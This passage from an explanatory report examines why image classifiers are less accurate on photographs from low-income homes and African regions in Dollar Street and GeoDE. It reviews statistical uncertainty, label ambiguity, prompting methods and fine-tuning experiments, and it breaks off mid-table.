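Low-income homes are at about the same disadvantage in every row, although the accuracy gap rises and then falls. For the three Meta models, the odds of a right answer are 4.4, 4.6 and 4.4 times as high for high-income homes as for low-income ones, and 3.1, 3.1 and 3.0 times as high for Europe as for Africa. By this measure, the narrowing from SEERv2 to DINOv3 is about what one would expect from models that improved at everything.

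People in poor homes still benefit from that kind of progress. SEERv2 got about 40 of every 100 photographs from low-income homes wrong, compared with about 30 for DINOv3. But a smaller gap in percentage points doesn't necessarily mean that a developer has done anything for poorer homes in particular.

Mahbub and Biswas (2026), in *STAMP*, found a similar pattern among 27 ImageNet classifiers. Their STAMP score predicts how well a model will perform on unfamiliar images. It is high if the model's outputs for two pictures of the same class are much more alike than its outputs for two pictures of different classes. Models with higher STAMP scores were more accurate on Dollar Street, with a rank correlation of 0.94 (1 would mean identical rankings).

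Those models also had larger income gaps in points, with a rank correlation of 0.75. The correlation for the relative gap was −0.38, which Mahbub and Biswas report as not significant. With 27 models, that falls just short of the usual significance threshold, so the relative gap may have shrunk a little.

Their sample had only 1,600 photographs, from homes with incomes between $210 and $1,841 a month. Gaviria Rojas and colleagues' poorest quarter ends at $200 and their richest begins at $1,998, so the sample contains no homes from either, and its "low-income" homes are middling by Dollar Street's standards. The study is evidence that better models gain more points on richer homes even within that narrower range, but it cannot show what happens among the poorest and richest homes.

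These tests cover image classifiers and the image-reading components that developers build into large chat models. None of them includes the chat models themselves, which many people now use to ask about photographs.

### Region or income?

African homes in Dollar Street are mostly poor and European ones are not, so a performance gap between the two continents could come from region or income. In *Pinpointing Why Object Recognition Performance Degrades Across Income Levels and Geographies*, Gustafson, Richards and colleagues (2023) found that 55% of the African photographs come from low-income homes and 7% from high-income ones. Half of the European photographs come from high-income homes and none from low-income ones.

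These counts allow a rough check on DINOv3's results. If income were all that mattered, each region's score would be the average of DINOv3's three income scores (69.6% for low, 85.7% for medium and 90.9% for high), weighted by the region's mix of incomes. For Africa that is

0.554 × 69.6 + 0.373 × 85.7 + 0.072 × 90.9 ≈ 77.2%.

| Region | Share of low / medium / high income | Score if only income mattered | Actual score |
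|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 55% / 37% / 7% | 77.2% | 76.7% |
| Asia | 12% / 76% / 12% | 84.4% | 83.0% |
| Americas | 9% / 57% / 33% | 85.9% | 88.0% |
| Europe | 0% / 50% / 50% | 88.3% | 90.7% |

Income alone would produce a gap of about 11 points between Africa and Europe, four-fifths of the actual 14.0. If only region mattered, the gap between low and high incomes would be about 6.6 points, less than a third of the actual 21.3. Income therefore seems to matter considerably more than region.

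The calculation has weaknesses. The two studies used somewhat different versions of Dollar Street and may have used different income cutoffs. Gustafson and colleagues' table also lists 1,443 medium-income photographs each for Africa and Europe, which could be a copying error. More fundamentally, 56% of all low-income photographs are African, so the low-income score partly measures performance on African photographs. Anything else that makes those photographs harder is therefore counted as an effect of income.

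Comparing rich and poor homes within one country is a cleaner approach. DeVries and colleagues did this for India, which has the most photographs, and accuracy still rose with income. They concluded that location and income each partly drive the results. They used 2,221 Indian photographs in groups of about 200. At their collection's average of 77 photographs per home, that is about 29 homes, or fewer than three per group. The individual points on their graph are therefore uncertain, though the overall trend fits the other evidence.

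Nwatu and colleagues used CLIP to measure the similarity between each Dollar Street photograph and its label, and found that average similarity also generally increased with household income. *Bridging the Digital Divide* (2023) had earlier found the same. Neither result separates the effect of income from that of location.

The opposite comparison, between homes with equal incomes in different regions, is hard to make with Dollar Street. It has no low-income photographs from Europe and only 280 high-income ones from Africa, which probably come from a handful of homes. GeoDE does not record income, so it cannot be used for this comparison.

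A model could show a small gap on images from Lagos offices and flats and still fail on images from poor homes nearby, so test data needs to record both location and some measure of wealth.

### How far chance affects the scores

Dollar Street has only about six homes per country, with about 95 photographs from each home. Photographs from one home are not independent evidence, because they share the same lighting, walls, camera and photographer, and a family that cooks on an unusual stove may own other unusual things. A model that fails on one photograph is therefore more likely to fail on others from the same home.

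Survey statisticians correct for this with a standard formula:

effective number of photographs = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × r)

where n is the number of photographs, m the number per home, and r a measure of how alike results within a home are. If r is 0, every photograph counts as a separate piece of evidence. If r is 1, all the photographs from a home succeed or fail together, and each home counts as one.

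Gaviria Rojas and colleagues were left with about 53 photographs per home after matching topics to ImageNet classes. A typical country might have six homes with 50 photographs each, 300 in total. The table shows the uncertainty in that country's score if the model gets half of the photographs right. The values of r are assumptions chosen to show the effect.

| Similarity within a home (r) | Effective number of photographs | 95% margin of error |
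|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | ±5.7 points |
| 0.05 | 87 | ±10.5 points |
| 0.1 | 51 | ±13.7 points |
| 0.2 | 28 | ±18.6 points |

Even these margins are too narrow, because the usual calculation assumes many homes. With only six homes, the ±13.7 becomes about ±18. For the difference between two such countries, the margin at r = 0.1 is more than 19 points before that correction. DeVries and colleagues found a gap of 15 to 20 points between the United States and Somalia or Burkina Faso, which is about as large as that margin, although the United States has more homes than most countries. Somalia has only 52 photographs in the 2022 version of Dollar Street, fewer than an average home supplies, so a score for Somalia there may be based on a single family's photographs.

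Comparing only the best and worst countries makes this worse. If a model were equally accurate in all 63 countries and chance alone typically moved each score by 7 points, as in the row for r = 0.1, the highest and lowest scores would still differ by more than 30 points on average. A reported gap between the best and worst countries in Dollar Street could therefore come entirely from chance, and a map of country scores shows broad patterns more reliably than rankings.

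Scores for whole regions are much less noisy. Dollar Street includes roughly 79 homes in Africa and about 65 in Europe. With the same assumptions, the margin of error for the difference between the two regions is under 6 points, well below the 14 to 17 point gaps researchers have found. The largest income gaps are even less likely to be due to chance.

Comparisons between models are also less noisy than one would expect from the country scores, because every model is tested on the same photographs from the same homes. An unusually hard home lowers both models' scores, so SigLIP 2's tiny but consistent improvements over SigLIP could be real. But the eight pairs all share one set of homes, so they are not eight independent confirmations.

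GeoDE has less of this problem, because its contributors supplied fewer than 14 photographs each on average. At r = 0.1 and 80% accuracy, the margin of error for the difference between two of its regions is under 2 points, or somewhat more with only the classes that match ImageNet's. CLIP's gap of 6.5 points is therefore very unlikely to be due to chance, while DINOv2's gap of 2.46 points is close to the smallest difference detectable with GeoDE.

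Researchers have adjusted in different ways for the clustering of Dollar Street's photographs by household and country. Goyal and colleagues' version had only 289 households with many images each, so they changed how they averaged the results to make the audit more reliable. *Digital Divides in Scene Recognition* (2024) tested recognition of bathrooms, bedrooms, kitchens and living rooms on 1,193 photographs. It used a random sample of up to ten per country so that countries with many photographs, such as India, would not dominate their continent's score. The cap also reduces the number of photographs from any one home. Neither adjustment adds homes, so any country with only one family in the collection would still be represented by that family alone.

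## Why do models fail on these photographs?

A model may mislabel a photograph from a poor home because the object looks different from those in its training data, or because the photograph's own label is poor. More varied training photographs might help a model trained only on steel stoves recognise a clay one, but they would not help with a clay pot that Gapminder tagged "refrigerator".

### What annotators saw in the pictures

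In *Exploring Why Object Recognition Performance Degrades Across Income Levels and Geographies*, the published version of their 2023 preprint, Gustafson, Richards and colleagues looked for the cause in the photographs themselves. They took the roughly 14,000 Dollar Street photographs whose topics match a class in the full ImageNet and chose three typical photographs for each class. Annotators in Indonesia compared every photograph with the three typical ones and marked which of 16 factors differed, including colour, pose, background, shape, texture, darkness and whether something blocked the view. The factors came from *ImageNet-X* (Youbi Idrissi, Bouchacourt and colleagues, 2023), which used them to study models' mistakes on ImageNet.

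Annotators ticked 3.2 factors per photograph on average, most often pose, background and pattern. For most factors, the rate hardly changed with income. The clear exception was texture, which they ticked for 10.2% of photographs from low-income homes, 4.2% from medium-income homes and 2.0% from high-income homes. They ticked it for 7.8% of photographs from Africa and 2% of those from Europe.

Gustafson and colleagues then checked which factors went with mistakes by a version of CLIP whose top-5 accuracy was 92.6% for high incomes and 66.9% for low ones. For each factor they calculated an error ratio:

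error ratio = (share of misclassified photographs with the factor − share of all photographs with it) ÷ share of all photographs with it

Suppose annotators marked 50 of 1,000 photographs, or 5%, for texture. The model gets 200 photographs wrong, and 19 of those, or 9.5%, are marked for texture. The error ratio is (9.5 − 5) ÷ 5 = 0.9, so texture is 90% more common among the mistakes than in the whole set. Equivalently, the model fails on 38% of the texture photographs (19 of 50), which is 1.9 times its 20% failure rate on all photographs.

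For CLIP, the real error ratio was 0.88 for texture, 0.76 for objects blocking the view and 0.73 for objects that appeared small. In low-income homes, the highest ratios were 1.7 for texture, 1.2 for blocked views and 0.9 for darkness. In high-income homes, small objects had the highest ratio, at 2.8, and texture was not in the top five. Texture, blocked views and unusual shapes were also among the leading factors for every other type of model in the study.

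The ratios for separate groups are harder to interpret than the overall ones. If every share in the formula came from the same group, the ratio could not exceed 1 ÷ (error rate) − 1, because a model cannot misclassify more than 100% of the photographs marked with a factor. Gustafson and colleagues give a texture ratio of 7.2 for African sofas, which would require CLIP to have misclassified at most 12% of them. But sofas were among its worst classes in Africa, so the comparison group must have been wider than African sofas. If the income figures also use a wider comparison group, texture could have a ratio of about 1.1 in low-income homes without making any photograph harder to classify, because annotators marked it there about twice as often as in the whole collection.

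Texture also cannot explain most of the income gap. CLIP failed on 33.1% of low-income photographs, but only 10.2% of all low-income photographs had the texture mark. Even if CLIP got every marked photograph wrong, and a more familiar texture would have corrected them all, texture would account for only about 10 points of the 25.7-point gap.

### Typical according to a model

The choice of typical photographs affects what the factors measure. Gustafson and colleagues used the three photographs that a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet had labelled correctly with the most confidence, rather than a representative stove or sofa for each part of the world. A tick for "texture" therefore means that a surface looks unlike the surfaces in those photographs. Since models do better on photographs from rich homes, most of the typical ones probably came from such homes. A woven bed might get no tick for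 texture if the typical beds were woven too.

The study's finding that models fail on pictures unlike the ones they find easy is partly circular, but only some differences from the typical picture seem to matter. Annotators ticked pose and background far more often than texture, yet neither was among the leading factors in CLIP's mistakes, and CLIP was less likely than usual to misclassify photographs that showed only part of an object. Gustafson and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis finds associations and cannot establish causes.

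Neither image resolution nor the number of ImageNet training pictures per class appears to explain much of the failure. Resolution had almost no correlation with whether a model was right, with coefficients between −0.035 and −0.003. The number of training pictures in a class had a weak correlation, between 0.10 and 0.22 depending on the model, and a correlation of 0.22 accounts for only about 5% of the variation. The training data could still be a cause, however. ImageNet could have thousands of pictures of stoves and almost none from a Burundian kitchen, and a count of pictures per class would not show this.

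A comparison of classes supports the idea that visible differences matter. For each class, Gustafson and colleagues measured how much the mix of ticked factors differed between income groups. It differed most for roofs, ceilings, diapers, radios and floors, and hardly at all for phones, pens and vegetable plots. Accuracy dropped about three times as much in the quarter of classes whose mix varied most with income as in the quarter whose mix varied least.

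Gustafson and colleagues also tested a remedy. They compared an ordinary ResNet-50 with one trained using a method that Robert Geirhos and colleagues had developed to make models rely less on texture and more on shape.

| Photographs | Ordinary ResNet-50 | Trained to rely less on texture |
|---|---|---|
| All | 32.2% | 33.0% |
| Low-income, with texture mark | 25.2% | 29.3% |
| African, with texture mark | 18.6% | 21.6% |
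| Asian, with texture mark | 24.4% | 25.0% |

The improved model did better, as expected, on low-income photographs with the texture mark, gaining 4.1 points. But fewer than 400 low-income photographs have the mark, so the model got at most about 16 more of them right, which adds about 0.4 points across all low-income photographs. Changing how a model handles texture is therefore at best a small part of the solution.

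### Why the gap is smaller on GeoDE

Models may show a much smaller regional gap on GeoDE than on Dollar Street partly because GeoDE's photo rules excluded dark pictures, blocked views and small objects, all of which were associated with CLIP's mistakes on Dollar Street.

Annotators marked most factors about equally often at every income, so bad light could create a gap only by doing more damage to photographs from poor homes. CLIP's error ratios suggest that it does, since blocked views and darkness were among the leading factors in its errors on photographs from low-income homes but not from high-income ones. A plausible explanation is that a model can recognise a familiar stove from a dim, partial view but needs a clear view of an unfamiliar one. GeoDE's rules ensure that both kinds of stove are clearly visible.

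GeoDE probably also leaves out the poorest homes, and a model choosing among its 40 labels has fewer chances to go wrong than one choosing among a hundred. Photographing the same objects in the same homes under both sets of rules would separate these effects.

Even in good photographs, the objects themselves differ between regions. Ramaswamy and colleagues found that CLIP recognised 88% of the fences in GeoDE's European photographs but only 60% in the African ones and 59% in the South-East Asian ones. It recognised 95% of stoves in the Americas and 67% in East Asia, and it often mistook Asian houses for religious buildings. To check whether chance could produce such differences, the researchers shuffled the photographs into six random groups 500 times and measured how much accuracy varied between groups. For 31 of the 40 objects, accuracy in at least one real region fell outside the range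 that chance would normally produce. This was still true of 21 objects under a stricter threshold that allowed for testing 40 at once.

Some of CLIP's worst scores on GeoDE may come from overlapping class names. CLIP recognised only 37.3% of the dustbins, against 82.8% of objects on average. GeoDE has a separate class called "waste container", and a person could reasonably use either name for many of the bins.

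### Labels that describe a use

The problem is more serious in Dollar Street, where some topics are defined by an object's use, as DeVries and colleagues noticed in 2019. The annotators in Gustafson and colleagues' study could also say whether they agreed with each photograph's label, and they disputed 2,476 labels, or 18.1%. The researchers wondered whether this reflected the annotators' own region, since an object that looks odd to an Indonesian might be ordinary to a Nigerian. They showed the disputed photographs to a second panel of 79 people from six countries. Panel members from a photograph's region rejected its label 49.1% of the time, compared with 46.8% for those from elsewhere. The researchers concluded that regional differences in how people see the labels are not a major source of variation in Dollar Street.

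That conclusion is about who disagrees, not whether the labels are accurate. The second panel still rejected nearly half of the labels that the first annotators had questioned, or around 9% of all the labels in the study. The panel saw only photographs whose labels the Indonesian annotators had disputed, so it could not catch a label that looked right to those annotators but wrong to everyone else.

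The panel's disputes were mostly in a few classes. It rejected the label "toilet paper" 88% of the time, "refrigerator" 84% and "toothbrush" 79%, but "medication" only 10%. People suggested "cooler" and "clay pots" for refrigerators, "stick", "branch" and "hand" for toothbrushes, and "bucket", "water tub" and "leaf" for toilet paper.

*Culture Affordance Atlas*, which catalogues the objects in Dollar Street by use, found a much higher rate of mismatch. On average across topics, the topic did not match the object in 38.25% of photographs. This figure can be correct alongside the 18.1%, because the two studies asked different questions:

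- Gustafson and colleagues asked people whether they agreed with a label. A person can look at a straw mat with a pillow on it and accept "bed".
- For the Atlas, Nwatu and colleagues first had AI models name the object in each photograph and then had OpenAI's GPT-4o compare that name with the topic. "Straw mat" and "bed" are different names, so GPT-4o could count them as a mismatch.

The Atlas also covered 270 topics, many of which have no counterpart in ImageNet, and gave each topic equal weight however few photographs it had. Some of its mismatches must be errors by the models. If the captioning model described the bathroom instead of the roll of paper in it, GPT-4o would have compared the wrong object. The team's manual corrections did not cover every photograph.

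The two findings are therefore compatible. People from different regions mostly agree about what a photograph shows. A Nigerian and an American can both recognize a clay pot, for example, but a photograph's topic often describes something else.

Gustafson and colleagues' tables suggest that these labels contribute to the income gap. Of the ten classes that the panel disputed most, four (toilet paper, sofas, showers and kitchen sinks) are also among the ten with the largest differences in CLIP's accuracy between income groups. With about 108 classes in the study, chance would produce an overlap of about one. Unfamiliar objects could explain part of the overlap, since a bucket used for washing is hard for a model to recognise as a shower and hard for a person to accept as one. But training on more photographs of buckets would not make "shower" the obvious name for them.

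A list of object names cannot solve this, because the same object can have different labels depending on how people use it. A photograph from a Malawian home on $84 a month shows charcoal under the topic "toothpaste", because the family cleans their teeth with it. One from a home in Togo on $321 a month shows charcoal under "stove/hob". A model that answers "charcoal" for both photographs names the object correctly but is marked wrong both times.

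### Minibuses and cars

*Classification Drives Geographic Bias in Street Scene Segmentation* (Nair, Tokas and colleagues, 2024) measured how much of a regional performance gap comes from mislabelling objects rather than failing to find them. The models it studied outline and label each object in a street photograph. They were trained on Cityscapes, a set of street scenes from Germany and neighbouring countries, and tested on 10,547 photographs from six continents in another collection, Mapillary Vistas.

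The score was the overlap between the model's outline and the correct one, as a share of the area the two cover together. An outline with the wrong label scored zero, however well it fitted. Nair and colleagues then merged classes that the models often confused (car with bus and truck, motorcycle with bicycle, person with rider) and scored the same outlines again. If a model had drawn a bus perfectly but called it a car, the bus now counted. These are the results for their main model:

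| Object | Africa, original | Europe, original | Difference | Africa, merged | Europe, merged | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bus | 0.17 | 0.43 | 0.26 | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.02 |
| Motorcycle | 0.24 | 0.46 | 0.22 | 0.34 | 0.46 | 0.12 |
| Rider | 0.29 | 0.46 | 0.17 | 0.43 | 0.55 | 0.12 |
| Truck | 0.33 | 0.47 | 0.14 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.10 |

The model found African buses almost as well as European ones but often called them cars. Nair and colleagues explain that many African buses are minibuses, which look like large European cars or vans. Motorcycles in Africa and Asia often have thin wheels, and the model mistook some of them for bicycles.

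Nair and colleagues attribute from 10% (for bicycles) to 90% (for buses) of the regional bias, measured as variation across all six continents, to wrong labels. Cars and people showed little bias to begin with. The African figures are rough because they come from only 154 photographs with 80 buses. For Faster-RCNN, one of the two older object detectors in the study, variation on buses instead rose by 32% after merging, because its scores outside Europe were already as good as its European ones and improved more.

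Nair and colleagues advise anyone using such a model in a new region without further training to consider broader labels, such as "four-wheeler". These may be enough for a system that only has to avoid hitting vehicles, but a count of public transport would be useless if it didn't separate minibuses from other four-wheelers.

### Labelling objects by function

Another option is to change the labels while keeping the same photographs and model. For the Atlas, Nwatu and colleagues replaced Dollar Street's topics with function labels, so that "bed" became "object that provides a place to sleep". GPT-4o described the function of each of the 270 topics in one sentence, and the team removed the topic's name from each description.

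Twenty-one people checked the function labels, three in each of seven countries: China, India, Ethiopia, Nigeria, the United States, Romania and Russia. In each country, the participants saw 30 labelled photographs and said whether each label fitted. They accepted 90% of the labels on average, from 87% in Nigeria to 97% in Romania. The check was lenient, because a vague label such as "object that helps with cleaning" would fit many photographs. It also covered at most 210 photographs.

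Nwatu and colleagues then tested how well CLIP and SigLIP 2 could find the right photographs from each kind of label. The model ranks the whole collection by similarity to a topic's label and, if the topic has 100 photographs, returns the top 100. Recall is the share of the topic's photographs that appear among them. For each topic, the researchers compared recall for the richer and poorer halves of homes. Function labels reduced the difference by a median of 6 percentage points for CLIP and 11 for SigLIP 2.

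Overall recall was lower with function labels than with topics, so some of the 6-point improvement probably came from worse results on photographs from rich homes rather than better results on those from poor homes. The function labels did help in individual cases. With them, CLIP found stoves, couches and water sources from homes in Malawi, Myanmar, Colombia and Burundi that it had missed with the topic names.

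Many of the new mistakes came from CLIP's tendency to respond to single nouns and ignore the rest of the sentence. Given "an object that cleans dishes and utensils", the label for dishwashers, it returned cooking utensils. Given "an object that provides a means to clean oneself", the label for toilet paper, it returned equipment for cleaning toilets.

Nwatu and colleagues therefore combined object names with descriptions of function, as in "a dishwasher that cleans dishes and utensils". With these labels, CLIP's similarity scores no longer rose with household income. Recall improved markedly for poorer homes and fell slightly for richer ones, a better balance than function labels alone gave.

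Dollar Street is a favourable test for this method. Its topics already group objects by use, and GPT-4o wrote the function labels from those topics, so the new labels partly match the categories used for scoring. Function labels would make less difference in a collection that tagged every clay pot "clay pot". They could still be useful, for instance to someone searching a photo archive for everything people sleep on.

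### Naming the country or the income

CLIP's prompts can also name the country where a photograph was taken. Buettner, Malakouti and colleagues (2024), in *Incorporating Geo-Diverse Knowledge into Prompting for Increased Geographical Robustness in Object Recognition*, changed the usual "a photo of a stove" to "a photo of a stove in Burundi" for photographs from Burundi. In a second approach, they asked GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI language model, how to recognise each object in each country. They gave it a description of a Japanese bathtub as an example (short, deep, square, next to a shower) and added its answers to the prompts.

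The table gives the top-1 accuracy of three versions of CLIP on 23,114 Dollar Street photographs in 95 classes. Accuracy is averaged over classes so that common objects don't dominate.

| CLIP version | Prompt | Africa | Europe | Regional gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | Usual | 43.7% | 59.1% | 15.4 points |
| | With country | 45.2% | 57.5% | 12.3 points |
| | With country and description | 45.3% | 60.8% | 15.5 points |
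| ViT-B/16 | Usual | 46.9% | 64.3% | 17.4 points |
| | With country | 49.6% | 63.9% | 14.3 points |
| | With country and description | 50.8% | 65.5% | 14.7 points |
| ResNet-50 | Usual | 38.0% | 53.0% | 15.0 points |
| | With country | 43.4% | 54.5% | 11.1 points |
| | With country and description | 43.0% | 56.4% | 13.4 points |

Adding the country narrowed the gap by 3 to 4 points in every version, though for ViT-B/32 half of that came from lower accuracy in Europe. Adding descriptions as well gave the best overall accuracy, but it raised accuracy in Europe too, so the gap narrowed less or not at all. A developer who wants the most correct answers for African users would have little reason to prefer either method.

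The descriptions provided much of their benefit even without geographic information. When GPT-3 described each object without mentioning a country, ViT-B/16's accuracy on photographs from Africa rose by 1.9 points, compared with 2.7 points with country-specific descriptions.

The method requires knowing the country, which a phone app can usually get from the phone's location but a web image search often cannot. The country also gives only a rough idea of how a home looks. GPT-3's descriptions of homes mentioned mud mostly for African countries, which fits some rural houses but not a flat in Lagos. Buettner and colleagues warn that such descriptions can be wrong or exaggerated.

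A more direct approach is to state the household's income in the prompt. Nwatu, Ignat and Mihalcea (2024), in *Uplifting Lower-Income Data*, added income or country to prompts and found that either one helped models retrieve the forms that objects commonly take in poorer homes. Translating the prompts into other languages did not work. But few apps would know a user's income, and a company might reasonably hesitate to guess it.

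Buettner and colleagues also developed a version that doesn't need the country of each photograph. It replaces the words "a photo of a" with four vectors that the model learns from examples, in this case 16 European photographs per class. Learning from European photographs alone could tie the labels too closely to European objects, so the training procedure minimises a sum of two terms:

loss = classification error on the European photographs + λ × (1 − average similarity between each learned label and the descriptions of that object in other countries)

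λ sets how strongly the descriptions constrain the labels, and Buettner and colleagues used a value of 4 for Dollar Street. With ViT-B/16, accuracy in Africa reached 57.2%, compared with 54.4% for the best earlier prompt-learning method. Accuracy in Europe was 73.6%, still 16.4 points higher than in Africa. Compared with CoOp, the standard method, accuracy was 2.5 points higher for low-income homes and 2.1 points higher for high-income ones.

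The learned prompts did better than CoOp trained directly on photographs from Africa, Asia and the Americas when CoOp had at most 12 photographs per class, or 1,140 in total. Written descriptions can therefore substitute for a very small set of diverse training photographs.

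## Does training on diverse photographs narrow the gap?

Training a model on photographs from poorer homes and neglected regions raises its accuracy there, often by a lot, and usually narrows the gap. It is harder to tell how much of the improvement comes from the places in the photographs. A model trained on part of a collection and tested on the rest also learns the collection's labels and the look of its pictures, which helps with homes of every kind. In the experiment that comes closest to separating these effects, training on poor homes recovered about half of the accuracy a model lost when it moved from richer to poorer homes. Most of the experiments date from 2019 to 2024 and use image classifiers that are small by today's standards.

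### Fine-tuning on Dollar Street

Gaviria Rojas and colleagues used Dollar Street for both training and testing. They kept the 21,536 photographs from the 96 topics that match ImageNet classes and put 60% in a training set, 20% in a validation set and 20% in a test set. Each family's photographs all went into the same set, so the model was never tested on a home it had trained on. They then fine-tuned a ResNet, already trained on ImageNet, for 15 epochs (passes through the training images), following the schedule in a standard tutorial without searching for better settings.

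The fine-tuned model's top-5 accuracy averaged 75.0%, and the paper calls it consistent across income quartiles. The table lists that average alongside the scores of the seven types of model trained only on ImageNet.

| Monthly income of the home | Average of seven ImageNet models | Fine-tuned ResNet | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| $27 to $200 | 18.0% | about 75% | 57 points |
| $200 to $684 | 34.1% | about 75% | 41 points |
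| $685 to $1,997 | 44.7% | about 75% | 30 points |
| $1,998 to $19,671 | 57.4% | about 75% | 18 points |

The 39.4-point gap seems to have disappeared, but the test is small enough that it could easily miss a remaining gap of five points. It covers about 80 homes (a fifth of 404), or 20 per quartile. If results within a home are as correlated as in the earlier calculation for Dollar Street's country scores (r = 0.1), the margin of error for the difference between two quartiles is about 9 points.

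The published summaries of the gain don't match the table. The paper's introduction reports a gain of "as much as 65%", but measured accuracy in the poorest quartile rose by 57 points, to more than four times its starting value. A gain of 65 points would require a starting score of about 10%, which may be what the weakest of the seven models got.

MLCommons, which distributes the dataset, announced at least 70% accuracy at every income, "an amazing increase of 50% or more". Accuracy for the poorest homes rose from 18% to 70%, a gain of 52 percentage points, so the 50% must mean points. It applies only to those homes, and the richest quartile gained about 18 points. The magazine IEEE Spectrum then reported that the data made ResNet "more than 50 percent more accurate". Most readers would take that to mean a rise from 18% to about 27%, which greatly understates the improvement for poor homes.

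### The missing control

Some of the gain came from learning the task and the dataset, not from seeing a wider range of incomes or places. The ImageNet models had to choose among 1,000 classes, while the fine-tuned model only had to separate 96 topics. It also learned how Gapminder uses those topics, for example that a clay pot can count as a refrigerator, and what Dollar Street photographs look like, which helped because the test pictures came from the same project and shooting list.

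ImageNet already has plenty of pictures from rich homes, so most of the 18 points gained in the richest quartile probably came from learning the labels and the style. The poorest quartile gained far more, even after allowing for its lower starting point. The odds of a right answer (right answers divided by wrong ones) rose about 14-fold there and about twofold in the richest quartile. But labels that describe a use instead of an object cause the most trouble in poor homes, so learning the labels would also help those homes most.

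A control experiment could settle this. It would fine-tune the same ResNet on the same number of Dollar Street photographs, all from rich homes, and test it on poor homes. That model would learn the labels and the style without seeing any poor homes, so its shortfall against a model trained on all incomes would show what the photographs of poor homes contributed. Gaviria Rojas and colleagues report neither this control nor a second one that would use the same number of web photographs of the same 96 topics.

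Jindal, Singh and Gadgil (2023), in *Classification for everyone*, ran an experiment close to the first control. They collected about 30,000 photographs in 131 classes from an earlier version of the Dollar Street website, split them into two groups at an income of $600 a month, and fine-tuned two ImageNet models on one group or the other. The figures are top-5 accuracy on held-out photographs.

| Trained on | Tested on | ResNet-18 | VGG16 |
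|---|---|---|---|
| Homes above $600 | Homes above $600 | 86.4% | 84.4% |
| Homes above $600 | Homes at or below $600 | 63.4% | 62.3% |
| Homes at or below $600 | Homes at or below $600 | 74.4% | 72.2% |

Every row uses the same labels and the same kind of photograph. The ResNet trained on photographs of richer homes scored 23 points lower on poorer ones, and training on poorer homes recovered 11 of those points. The remaining 12-point gap could come from harder photographs, ambiguous labels or a smaller training set.

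The 11-point figure may be too high. Jindal and colleagues do not say that they kept each family's photographs together in either the training set or the test set, as Gaviria Rojas and colleagues did. If they split the photographs at random, the model trained on poorer homes had trained on many of the kitchens in its test, while the model trained on richer homes had trained on none of them.

### Training on GeoDE

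Ramaswamy and colleagues controlled for the amount of training data. They trained one model on 38,353 ImageNet photographs of GeoDE's classes. For a second model, they replaced 29,820 of those photographs with GeoDE ones, 4,970 from each of the six regions, leaving 8,533 from ImageNet.

To describe the images, both models used the same ResNet-50, which had been trained without labels on Flickr pictures that show no people. Only the final step, which turns the description into a label, was trained on the two sets. The table gives accuracy on GeoDE photographs held back from training.

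| Region | ImageNet only | ImageNet and GeoDE | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Europe | 69.9% | 90.0% | 20.1 |
| West Asia | 69.4% | 88.2% | 18.8 |
| Americas | 68.6% | 89.1% | 20.5 |
| South-East Asia | 67.3% | 86.5% | 19.2 |
| East Asia | 63.3% | 86.4% | 23.1 |
| Africa | 62.7% | 86.7% | 24.0 |
| Average | 66.9% | 87.8% | 20.9 |

The gap between Europe and Africa fell from 7.2 points to 3.3. East Asia is now the lowest-scoring region, so the full regional gap is 3.6 points, half its earlier size.

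Europe's odds of a right answer were 1.38 times Africa's both before and after training on the GeoDE photographs. The gap in accuracy narrowed as one would expect from a model that improved equally everywhere, as with Meta's three generations of image models. African users still benefit, since the model now gets 13 of every 100 African photographs wrong instead of 37, but these figures show no benefit specific to Africa.

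Ramaswamy and colleagues suspected that much of the gain came from the collection's style, so they tested adding one region at a time. For example, they replaced some ImageNet pictures with African GeoDE pictures and measured accuracy on both Africa and Europe. The model had seen no European GeoDE photographs, so a rise in Europe's score would suggest that it had learned something common to all of GeoDE, such as its well-lit, close-up objects. Europe's score did rise, but the added region's score rose more, so the regional content also helped. Accuracy had not levelled off by the time all of a region's photographs were in use.

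The objects that gained most were much the same whichever region's photographs the team added. Spices, waste containers and cleaning equipment ranked near the top for almost every region, which again suggests that a good part of the benefit is not specific to a region.

### Testing on a different collection

A stricter test is to train a model on one project's photographs and evaluate it on another's. A simple classifier can tell GeoDE from Dollar Street with 96.1% accuracy, and GeoDE from ImageNet with 96.0%, so a model that has only learned GeoDE's style should improve less on Dollar Street than on GeoDE.

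Ramaswamy and colleagues tested both of their models on 13 classes that the two collections share. Reported average accuracy rose from 60% to 69%.

| Class | ImageNet only | ImageNet and GeoDE |
|---|---|---|
| Light fixture | 36% | 63% |
| Cleaning equipment | 19% | 36% |
| Hand soap | 49% | 65% |
| Cooking pot | 49% | 61% |
| Plate of food | 84% | 96% |
| Toy | 50% | 58% |
| Bicycle | 92% | 95% |
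| House | 88% | 91% |
| Chair | 86% | 88% |
| Light switch | 77% | 79% |
| Medicine | 80% | 78% |
| Stove | 89% | 85% |
| Dustbin | 76% | 68% |

The simple average of the 13 classes is 67% before and 74% after, so the reported averages probably give more weight to classes with more photographs. By either calculation, the gain is much smaller than the 20.9 points on GeoDE itself.

Ten classes improved and three got worse. Stoves may have got worse because GeoDE defines a stove narrowly, so training on it does little to teach a model to label a charcoal burner as a stove. For dustbins, the model may have been confused by GeoDE's separate class for waste containers.

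The result does not show whether the gap narrowed. Dollar Street records the income of every home, but Ramaswamy and colleagues did not break down the 13 classes by income or region, so the nine-point improvement could have come mostly from richer homes. GeoDE's photographs also resemble Dollar Street's more than web pictures do, simply because people photographed ordinary things around them. Phone pictures of homes in Ohio might therefore have produced some of the same improvement.

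The team also trained a model on 250 Dollar Street photographs of the shared classes and tested it on the rest of Dollar Street. Matching its performance took 3,000 GeoDE photographs. On GeoDE's own test, a model trained on all 4,788 Dollar Street photographs did worse than one trained on 250 from GeoDE.

Ramaswamy and colleagues take this to mean that each GeoDE image is more valuable. A more obvious interpretation is that photographs from the target collection help far more than photographs from elsewhere, whichever collection is the target. At GeoDE's price of $1.08 each, 250 pictures cost $270 and 3,000 cost $3,240. A developer serving a particular group of users would probably do better to commission a few hundred pictures from them than to add thousands from a general collection. The 12-to-1 rate probably overstates the advantage, though, because the 250 Dollar Street pictures were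 a random sample and would have shared homes with many of the test pictures.

Richards and colleagues took a vision transformer already trained on ImageNet, retrained only its last layer on Dollar Street for five epochs, and tested it on GeoDE.

| | Dollar Street, before | Dollar Street, after | GeoDE, before | GeoDE, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
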